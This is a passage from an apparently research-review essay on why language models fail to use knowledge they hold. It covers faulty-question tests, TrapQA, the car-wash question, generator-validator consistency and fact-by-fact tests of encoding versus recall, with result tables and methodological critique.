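A cleaner comparison keeps the material the same and changes only the task. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) collected more than 15,000 faulty science questions from about 100 students and tested models on 1,000 that two annotators had independently judged impossible to answer as written. Each model got every question in three ways: on its own, with a hint to say so if something prevented a valid answer, and with a direct request to say whether the question had an issue.

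| Model | Noticed the fault unprompted | With the hint | When asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

In one question, a collection of card decks has 543 club cards, and Jake holds 561 of them and returns 111. When asked directly, GPT-4 objected that Jake could not hold more cards than there were. But when given only the question, it calculated 543 − 561 + 111 and answered 93. Ahn and colleagues compared 646 such pairs of GPT-4 answers. In about 35% of them, the model did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible, and in about 25% it answered only the part of the question that made sense.

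The gap is large, but the last column probably overstates the models' knowledge. Every question in the test was faulty, so a model that objected to every one would score 100%. Asking the models to look for an issue also suggests that there is one.

Not every unprompted answer is a failure, either. Another question gave a classifier's accuracy as 95%, its precision as 90% and its recall as 85% on balanced data, and asked for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Those three figures can't all be true, because that precision and recall would give an accuracy of about 88%. But F1 doesn't depend on accuracy, so GPT-4's answer of 0.874 follows correctly from the precision and recall given, and a teacher might well have accepted it.

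The researchers then trained Qwen on its own outputs from both kinds of prompt, to make it first decide whether a question was valid. It became substantially better at objecting to faulty questions without a hint. Since no stronger model supplied the judgements, the improvement supports the view that Qwen could already recognise many of the faults.

### Knowing both candidates and choosing the wrong one

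Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, test separately whether a model knows each relevant fact. Their test, TrapQA, describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a detail that rules one of them out. A typical description fits both Albert Einstein and the physicist Edward Witten until the last detail, which is that this person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between the two names. In separate conversations, it also has to say whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did.

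There are 2,925 such questions. The last column of the table covers only those where the model got both of the separate facts right.

| Model | Thinking | Wrong choices | Wrong choices with both facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 7.9% |
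| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.1% | 2.6% |

GPT-5.2 with high thinking seems to have rarely guessed on both of the separate facts, even though these were yes-or-no questions. Exactly one of the two answers is always yes, so a model that guessed independently on both would get both wrong as often as it got both right. GPT-5.2 got both wrong only 17 times in 2,925. It must have guessed on just one of the facts more often, but knowing the other should be enough to decide between two candidates.

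Faulty questions don't explain much of the error either. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight set-ups made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. So the models could compare the candidates when given the facts. Their errors came from failing to recall the right fact during the task, which makes them borderline cases between poor recall and unused knowledge. Some may also be due to random variation in sampling, and repeating each question would show how many.

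More thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, GPT-5.2 a little and Gemini not at all. Gemini's low error rates are hard to compare with the other models' because Gemini helped write the questions.

Hu and colleagues explain the errors by what is common in training text. In their model of the process, the prompt activates a correct line of association and a tempting one, and the odds of a wrong answer rise the more common the tempting one was in training compared with the correct one:

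P(wrong) / P(right) ≳ (frequency of the tempting association / frequency of the correct one) × (how strongly each leads to its answer)

The proof assumes that nothing else in the prompt changes the balance between the two associations. This nearly assumes the result, because the open question is why the decisive detail doesn't change that balance. The researchers had no access to the training text, but they did test one simple version of the idea, that models favour the more famous person. The results did not support it. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, but every model made errors less often on those questions than on the rest.

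A second part of TrapQA has 500 everyday scenarios, each with a choice between two actions. In one, an inspector is waiting to test the brakes of a trailer, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. DeepSeek V3.2 with thinking turned off chose wrongly in 36.4% of the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 16.2%, GPT-5.2 in 8.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 3.6%. At least one of the four models chose wrongly in 211 of the 500 scenarios.

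This part has no separate questions testing what the models know, and no human scores. Few people would think that an inspector could test a trailer that isn't there, so ignorance probably doesn't explain that error. Other answers are debatable, such as the choice between messaging a lighting operator during a live show and tapping them on the shoulder.

### Walking to the car wash

The best-known question of this type spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They have to drive, because the car needs to be there. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, by Opper, a company that runs a gateway to many AI systems, reports that 42 of the 53 answered "walk" on a single try. When Opper repeated the question, only five were right every time.

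Experiments with prompts suggest that these models know, as one would expect, that a car wash washes cars. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question with the distance set at 100 metres. It was wrong in all 20 trials. Adding details about the user's car and where it was parked raised its score to 30%. Making the model set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering raised it to 85%, although this gave it no new information.

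The effect is fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when given the same framework on its own, and each answer mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. When the framework was part of a longer prompt of the kind used in commercial products, accuracy fell to between 0 and 30%.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* that such failures come from suppressed knowledge. They wrote 1,145 requests that sound ordinary but can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could prompt a model to calculate instead of noticing the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, recognising the problem and declining to go along with it 54.8% of the time. The researchers kept only requests that a strong model had already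 failed, so, as with Humanity's First Exam, the results don't show how often models fail in everyday use.

Wu and colleagues then followed up on the cases in which a model had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway. They asked four of the models about the problem again, without the original task, and all four gave a sound answer in more than 90% of these cases. For Claude Opus 4.6, these cases were about a quarter of its failures. In most of the others, it had never mentioned the problem, and the follow-up doesn't show whether it had the relevant knowledge.

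### When "drive" is the wrong answer

A model that says to drive to the car wash may just favour driving, without taking into account that the car has to be there to be washed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that one can check this by asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, where walking is fine. They wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a few words at most. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp makes it possible to carry the item by hand. Five people rated each version, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which the raters clearly agreed.

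Their main measure is selectivity:

selectivity = P(cautious choice when the constraint applies) − P(cautious choice when it doesn't)

A model that always answers "drive" or always answers "walk" scores 0. These are five of the ten models tested in July 2026, with the human raters for comparison.

| | Cautious choice, constraint applies | Cautious choice, no constraint | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
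| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but nearly one in five times it applied one that wasn't there. The human score is somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep. The strongest models still come close to it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro slightly exceeds it.

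The pairs also give reason to doubt that prompting fixes the problem. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, including one that told the model to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. Jo's framework may do better, but Jo tested it on a question where "drive" was always correct, so the result can't show whether the framework also makes models answer "drive" when walking would work.

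In seven models with downloadable weights, Li and colleagues could measure the preference directly. They took the logarithm of the probability of "walk" minus that of "drive", so that a score above zero favours walking, and varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. If a model understood that the car had to come along, its score should stay below zero at every distance. Instead, the scores fell with distance in almost the same way as they did for a trip to a coffee shop:

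score for the car wash ≈ score for the coffee shop + a constant

The constant was negative in every model, so the need to bring the car shifted all of them towards driving. In six of the seven, the shift was too small to outweigh a short distance, and those models switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving at every distance, but mainly because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was only 0.9, and the constant of −2.5 took it below zero.

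The relevant fact affected every model's answer, but in most models the distance affected it more. So the models were not simply using the fact or ignoring it.

By mid-2026, models' answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. GPT-5.4 and five other models all answered correctly in Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away*, but that version hinted at the answer by offering "take my car" as the alternative to walking. In another poll by Opper, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered "drive" while a different model still recommended walking. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 47% of the time on scenarios of the same type, where something has to be brought along. The ten models answered "drive" an average of 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. A correct answer to the original question is now weak evidence,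 because the question and its solution may be in newer models' training text.

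## Producing an answer and judging one

A researcher can turn almost any question into two tasks by having a model answer it and then asking the model whether a given answer is right. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) did this with Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The model favoured "yes" when asked "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?" But when continuing "A poodle is a kind of", it gave "mammal" a low probability compared with other answers for which it strongly favoured "yes". It also made the opposite error, answering "no" when asked whether olives are fruit even though "fruit" was its most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of".

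This mismatch is called the generator-validator gap. The model is the generator when it produces an answer and the validator when it judges one.

### From contradictions to log-odds

In September 2023 ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but said "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) report this example in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, and were the first to measure how often a model's judgments agree with its own answers. A model that approved every answer would appear consistent, so they used two designs to prevent this. In some tasks, the model wrote both a right and a wrong answer and then judged them. In others, it chose between two options in random order. Guessing would give 50% agreement in either design.

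GPT-4's judgements were consistent with its own answers 75.8% of the time on average, ranging from 95.3% on trivia questions to 52.0% on a task that required writing in character. In one example, the model had to answer as an advocate for gun control, but the prompt asked for the benefits of the right to bear arms. If the model wrote in favour of gun rights and then judged that a gun-rights advocate had written the text, the test counted a contradiction, even though the judgement was right. Like the incoherence test for concepts, this test can't distinguish a confused understanding from a failure to carry out the task.

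It also covers only the answers that a model happens to write. A model that says "dog" when asked about poodles and then approves of "dog" passes, whatever it makes of "mammal". Rodriguez and colleagues therefore compare the two tasks across many possible answers, using log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 95% has about 2.9 and 5% about −2.9. For the generator, p is the probability of the answer's first word or word fragment. For the validator, it is in effect the probability of "yes" as against "no". The measure of consistency is the correlation between the two sets of log-odds, which is 1 when they rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no such relation. These invented figures show how it works:

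| Answer | Chance of producing it | Log-odds | Chance of "yes" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 60% | 0.4 | 98% | 3.9 |
| mammal | 1% | −4.6 | 95% | 2.9 |
| wolf | 2% | −3.9 | 20% | −1.4 |
| cat | 0.1% | −6.9 | 2% | −3.9 |

The correlation here is 0.78. If the model produced "mammal" 20% of the time, it would be 0.98.

On real questions about what kind of thing something is, Gemma-2-2B's correlation between the two tasks was 0.76. Part of that arises because both tasks separate right answers from wrong ones. The correlation was 0.55 among the right answers alone and 0.45 among the wrong ones. On trivia questions, where the test contained only right answers, it was 0.19.

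### How the gap opens and closes

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, followed the gap as models learned, retained and replaced facts. They read it in two ways. In the search-engine reading, a user brings an answer to check, and α is the chance that it is wrong:

judging score = (1 − α) × P(accepts a right answer) + α × P(rejects a wrong answer)

A model that always gave the more likely verdict would score α or 1 − α, whichever is larger, so they subtract that amount. In the self-improvement reading, the model judges its own answers, so α is its error rate and the gap is its judging score minus its accuracy at producing answers. This version doesn't correct for a model that always gives the same verdict. A model that answers correctly 30% of the time and rejects all its answers would score 70% as a judge, which gives a gap of 40 points without any ability to judge.

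Their controlled experiment used the first reading. The researchers invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They trained eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on the sentences and tested them with questions not in the training data. Every model learned to judge a fact before it could produce it. The gap usually closed with more training, though it persisted throughout in Phi-4 Mini, one of the smallest models. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts from Wikipedia, the ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly and then levelled off.

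They also rewrote the training sentences to give a different answer. The models then produced only the new answer, but judged both the old and new answers correct. The new sentences did not state that the old answer had become false.

It is unclear how much knowledge the judging task in these experiments required. The wrong pairings that Davidson and colleagues describe match an invented cure with a real disease, such as Hoibalbali for malaria. A model could reject these and accept the right pairing merely because only the right one combined two strange words from its recent training. A harder test would pair invented names from different facts. It would also show whether the models that accepted two answers would have accepted any answer.

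The tests of commercial models used wrong answers that were closer to the correct ones. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models for closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The wrong values differed from the correct ones by up to 2% for the index and up to ten points for basketball. The models could neither produce nor judge answers about events with little coverage. They could judge but not produce answers about events with more coverage, and could do both for the events with the most coverage.

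For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If Alice gives the right score and Bob a wrong one, and the model judges each independently, it will accept only Alice's score in about 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88), only Bob's in 2.4%, both in about 10% and neither in about 18%.

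However, the gap averaged over the three kinds of event may be due to guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses on the rest, it will judge k + (1 − k)/2 of them correctly, even if it guesses one verdict more often than the other. The last column gives k, calculated from the judging score.

| Model | Right when producing | Right when judging | Share known, allowing for guesses |
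|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 73% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 34% |

The first and last columns nearly match. Davidson and colleagues conclude from the uncorrected figures that the gap is wider in smaller models, but the corrected figures show no such trend. The 2013 basketball scores are better evidence of a gap, because the same correction gives 68% known and 50% produced. Even there, judging a score takes less exact knowledge than producing one, since a model that remembers only who won can reject any score that makes the other team the winner.

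More thinking did not help the models produce these facts. GPT-5.4 produced 45% of them with both low and medium thinking. Going from low to medium raised the share of right answers it accepted from 82% to 90%, but slightly lowered the share of wrong answers it rejected, from 64% to 61%.

A final test used weekly song charts to check whether old answers persist after newer ones replace them. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same rank in a neighbouring week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. Later weeks confused Gemini 3 Flash about as much as earlier ones, which suggests that it was mixing up dates more than relying on outdated facts. GPT-5.4, however, was confused more by earlier weeks.

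### When judging is harder

Judging also has an advantage over answering in difficult reasoning. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to hard, open-ended maths problems, and they judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. They therefore did better than if they had approved every step, which would only have matched the share of correct steps. On solutions that were mostly wrong, though, rejecting every step would also have beaten that share. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that skill at judging rose faster with model strength than skill at answering on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The same caution applies here, because a judge that rejects every answer scores 80% if only 20% of the answers are right.

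The advantage shrinks when a model judges its own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave six models wrong answers to questions about medical images without revealing which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how persuasive each author's errors were, every model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of others, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A judge that accepts 20% of other models' errors would therefore accept 37 to 68% of its own. This would be expected if the false belief behind a model's answer also informs its verdict, so agreement between the two can be a sign of a shared error.

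Tempting alternatives also make judging harder. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argues that models, unlike people, can produce good work without understanding it. On 10 of 13 language tests, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or both wrote better answers than people but were worse at picking the right one from a list. GPT-4 chose the correct summary of an article every time when the other options were off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People did well with both kinds. These models are old, but the drop from 100% to 19% on one task shows that a model's ability to recognise the right answer can depend heavily on the alternatives.

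### Several right answers

A gap between the two tasks need not mean a fault in the model. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question asking for the name of a sudden blockage in the heart's blood supply. A judge should approve both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", but a model that writes like people will usually say "heart attack".

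A model asked to name a noble gas has seven correct answers to choose from. The probabilities of all its possible answers must add up to 100%, so if it splits them evenly among the seven gases, each gets only about 14%. A model judging whether an element is a noble gas considers each element separately, so it can give a 99% probability to "yes" for all seven. The poodle mismatch looks harmless for the same reason, since few people would say "mammal" if asked what a poodle is.

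The 2026 paper derives how the two tasks should relate in an ideal reasoner that never gives an answer it believes to be wrong, or a right one when asked for a wrong one:

odds that the answer is right = (chance of giving it when asked for a right answer / chance of giving it when asked for a wrong one) × r

The factor r reflects how readily the reasoner picks that answer in each case. Suppose a model asked for a noble gas says "helium" 40% of the time and "oganesson" 0.1% of the time. Asked for something that is not a noble gas, it says "helium" 0.4% of the time and "oganesson" 0.001%. Each answer is 100 times as likely in the first case as in the second, so if r is 1, the judge should be about 99% sure that each is a noble gas, even though the model says "helium" 400 times as often as "oganesson".

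Nobody can measure r, and the researchers assume that it is close to 1. That seems doubtful, because most questions have far more wrong answers than right ones. But the error matters little if r is similar for all the answers to one question, since the researchers only compare answers to the same question.

Correcting for how common an answer is, by subtracting its log-probability without the question, shrank the gap between producing and judging before any training. When Gemma-2-9B had to name examples of a category, the correlation between the two rose from 0.32 to 0.50. On tasks with detailed instructions, such as writing an email with at least ten placeholders, it rose from 0.16 to 0.44. In a test of Python programs with a larger model, the same correction lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22, while a correction based on asking for wrong answers raised it slightly, to 0.39.

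This explanation works for right answers that a model rarely gives but readily approves. It doesn't cover the olives example, where the model rejected its own top answer. Some cases of that kind are harmless too. If a model must name the score of a forgotten basketball game, its best guess might have a 30% chance of being right, so it should say no when asked whether that score is correct.

### What the test format hides

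A gap may also result more from the test than from the model. The grammar experiment in the first section showed that a task demand can hide knowledge that a simpler format reveals. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) asks whether such demands hold back weaker models more than stronger ones, just as they hold back younger children more than older ones.

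They tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and no post-training. For number puzzles and trick problems, they compared producing an answer with choosing one from a list. In one trick problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is the tempting answer. For grammar and for predicting the last word of a passage, they compared asking the model directly with reading its probabilities.

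Models generally did better in the less demanding format, and the advantage was smaller for larger models. The statistical test supported this trend for three of the four abilities, but not for the trick problems. The Pythia models mostly did not follow it. In a separate test of one model at ten stages of training, the ability appeared earlier in the less demanding format.

Guessing could produce part of this pattern. A model with no ability will pick the right one of two options half the time but almost never produce the right answer itself, so it will show a large gap without having any hidden ability. The smallest Pythia model's gap on the trick problems was infinite, presumably because it produced no right answers. The results for grammar and word prediction are more convincing because both grammar formats have the same 50% chance of a lucky guess, and the word test compares probabilities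 directly.

The same problem arises with facts in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026). Some small models almost never produced the right author of a book or founder of a company, but still preferred the right name to a random one at least 50% of the time. Chance alone would give 50%, so that minimum alone isn't evidence of knowledge. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) uses a stricter test for words. It counts a model as failing to produce a word only if all 21 attempts to name it from its definition miss, and as recognising the word only if the model picks it from four options in at least three of four different orders. Random guessing would pass the recognition test about 5% of the time.

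Choosing an answer is not always easier than producing one. Hu and Frank suggest that *The Generative AI Paradox* found models worse at choosing because some of its options were designed to mislead them. Researchers will pick easier or harder options depending on whether they want to find hidden ability or expose weakness, so a gap between producing and choosing means little unless the paper reporting it describes the options.

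### Training the two to agree

Li and colleagues found in 2023 that a model can learn consistency from its own answers. They had Alpaca-30B, an early open model, produce answers and judge them, then trained it only on the pairs in which the answer and the judgment agreed. The training used no information about which answers were right. After three rounds, the model's consistency had risen from 65.1% to 94.1%. Training on all the pairs, including the contradictory ones, did not help.

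On some tasks, accuracy rose much less than consistency. On trivia questions, consistency rose from 79.9 to 96.4%, but accuracy rose only from 66.3 to 67.5% at producing answers and from 65.4 to 69.6% at judging them. The model mostly learned to judge its own answers correct, whether or not they were. Its success rate at writing in character improved far more, doubling from 42 to 84%.

In 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues took pairs of answers and trained models to make "yes" more likely, when judging, for whichever answer they were more likely to produce. The correlation between a model's likelihood of producing an answer and its likelihood of accepting it rose by an average of 0.32. For Gemma-2-2B, it rose from 0.76 to 0.94 on questions about kinds of things, with only a small loss of accuracy. On trivia questions it rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but performance fell sharply. The share of right answers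 whose first word or fragment was among the model's 100 likeliest fell from 89% to 45%, and the share of right answers it accepted when judging fell from 64% to 40%. Llama models got only slightly worse at producing right answers. The method treats every mismatch as an error, so it can make a model less likely to accept answers that are right but rarely given.

The same group's 2026 method works in the other direction and includes the correction for common wording. Rodriguez and colleagues adjusted the generator to rank answers to a question as the judge did, and also trained the model on some answers marked right or wrong. With Gemma-4-31B on Python programs, the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.76, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method. The chance that a right program outranked a wrong one rose from 73% to 94%, and the model did not get worse at judging.

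Some of that gain came from the marked answers, because training on those alone brought the figure to 85%. With another model, Qwen-3.5-9B, training on the marked answers alone gave a better ranking than the full method. The researchers also added correct programs with variable names in capitals, to test answers that are right but unlikely. Such programs favour a method that corrects for rarity. Above all, the researchers ranked fixed sets of answers and did not show that the answers a model gives are right more often.

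Other researchers train models directly to judge answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) rewards a model for correct verdicts on its own solutions and reports that this improves its reasoning. Such training seems to require a model that is already capable. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), it raised the judging accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model by 10% but barely changed that of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and using the smaller model to judge its own answers did not improve them. A model may learn more from another model's judgments than from its own. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that the judge whose choices most improved a model's answers was usually a different model, and that training several models on one another's signals narrowed the gap between each model and its strongest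 judge.

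## Testing fact by fact what is stored and what can be recalled

The tests described so far compare two versions of a question, or two tasks that need the same knowledge. Calderon and colleagues, who gave the example about Oasis's first gig, instead gave 13 language models ten tests on each of 2,150 facts. They used the results to separate facts a model had never stored from facts it had stored but couldn't recall.

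### Ten tests of one fact

The facts, collected under the name WikiProfile, come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which were very probably part of every model's training text. One of the facts concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of the group Friends Again.

| Test | What the model gets | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
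| Completion | The article's opening, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | The same opening, then a question asking for the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question | A question asking which bassist formed Love and Money with the other three | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question, casual wording | The same question as someone might put it in conversation | Bobby Paterson |
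| Reverse question | A question asking which band Bobby Paterson formed with the other three | Love and Money |
| Reverse question, casual wording | The same question as someone might put it in conversation | Love and Money |
| Four multiple-choice tests | Each direct and reverse question again, with four options | As above |

The completion task and the question in context test whether the model has encoded the fact, because both resemble the training text that contained it. The researchers added the question in context because a post-trained model may continue the passage sensibly without naming anyone. The direct and reverse questions test whether the model can produce the fact without the passage, and the multiple-choice tests show whether it can recognise the fact.

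Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the facts, wrote the questions, and ran web searches to weed out questions with more than one right answer. The researchers then read 237 facts on which four strong models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 with faulty questions. They found only three errors in another sample of 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong, so bad questions probably explain few of the failures.

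Each model answered every question eight times without thinking and eight times with it. The grade for a question is:

g = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

Vague and partly right answers don't count either way. The rules for a fact are:

encoded: g > 0.5 on completion or on the question in context

known: g > 0.5 on both direct questions and both reverse questions

Suppose a model completes the Love and Money passage correctly six times out of eight. It also passes both direct questions and the casual reverse question, but gets the other reverse question right only four times out of eight. It encodes the fact but doesn't know it, because 0.5 is not above 0.5. If it gets that question right seven times when it thinks first, and still passes the others, it recalls the fact with thinking. There are five such profiles:

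| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

### What the 13 models stored and recalled

The figures are percentages of the facts for each model.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
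|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5 | 11.4 | 12.6 | 73.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 18.1 | 13.0 | 66.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4 | 26.9 | 19.2 | 45.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.0 | 19.0 | 20.3 | 43.5 | 3.2 |
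| GPT-4.1 mini | 14.9 | 28.1 | 14.6 | 41.1 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26 to 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and with thinking this fell to 11 to 12%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models' errors now come mainly from failing to recall facts they have stored.

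The researchers looked for facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that even small models would have encoded some of them. The 95% figure therefore doesn't measure how much these models know about the world, and more obscure facts would surely produce more encoding failures. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, and today's models may do better on every measure.

In the Gemma 3 family, the 27-billion-parameter model encoded more facts than the 1-billion-parameter model and directly recalled a larger share of those it encoded, about 47% compared with 6%. As a share of all the facts, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% with the larger model, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues take these changes to mean that a bigger network improves storage more than access, but the larger model also had far more encoded facts that it could fail to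 recall. It may also have encoded its facts more strongly, a difference that the test would miss because it labels each fact only as encoded or not.

### How the rules widen the gap

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four questions. This difference in rules widens the gap between the share of facts encoded and the share known. A model that passed each test 93% of the time, independently, would encode 99.5% of the facts and know only 75%. Gemini 3 Pro's actual figures were 98% and 72%, so a uniform failure rate of about 7% could produce nearly the same result without any special difficulty in recalling facts.

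Real results are not independent, and GPT-5's figures show roughly how they overlap. Among the facts it encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%. If failures in the two directions were unrelated, it would pass all four questions for about 61% of these facts, but it did so for about 65%. Its recall failures without thinking therefore fall mostly into two separate groups of facts, one hard to recall in the direct direction and the other hard to recall in reverse.

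Both encoding tests require the model to name the bassist, not the band, so the direct questions, which do the same, are a fairer comparison than the reverse ones. GPT-5 failed to recall about 17% of the facts it had encoded when only the direct questions counted, and 35% when the reverse questions counted too. Even the first figure is a little unfair, because the model had to pass two direct questions but only one encoding test. Comparing one completion with one question would be fairer.

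The cut-off of 0.5 matters less. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when the researchers required a grade above 0.99, which allows no wrong answers. At every cut-off they tried, more than 10% of the facts were ones these models could recall only when they reasoned before answering.

The objection weakens one of the study's best-known results, which concerns rare facts. It doesn't affect the comparison between answering with and without thinking, because the model has to pass the same four questions each time, or the comparison between direct and reverse questions, because there are two of each.

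### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. They conclude that models store rare facts almost as well as popular ones but have much more trouble recalling the rare ones.

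The scoring rules alone could produce this contrast. Suppose a model passes any test on a popular fact 96% of the time and any test on a rare fact 89% of the time, independently. It would be scored as encoding 99.8% of the popular facts and 98.8% of the rare ones, but as knowing 85% and 63% of them. A 7-point difference on every test becomes a 1-point difference in encoding and a 22-point difference in recall. A narrow gap in encoding and a wide gap in recall are therefore weak evidence that rarity affects recall more than storage.

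Gemini 3 Pro passed an encoding test for nearly all the rare facts, but direct recall still failed for more than a third of those it passed. Older research often attributed errors about rare facts to a lack of capacity in the network, but that doesn't explain why a model fails to recall a fact when it can complete the passage containing it.

Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. The researchers say that thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest, which is true in percentage points, but rare facts also had more room to improve. Thinking recovered about 55% of the rare facts that the model had encoded but not recalled, and about 73% of the popular ones.

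### Reversed questions and reworded ones

Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. This is the "reversal curse", which researchers first demonstrated by training models on invented facts. For GPT-5 the difference was 9 points, and thinking reduced it to 2. For 40 to 50% of the facts that larger models didn't know without thinking, they failed only the reverse questions.

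When the models had four options to choose from, reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones. They were easier for nine of the models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the connection in both directions but have trouble producing it in one.

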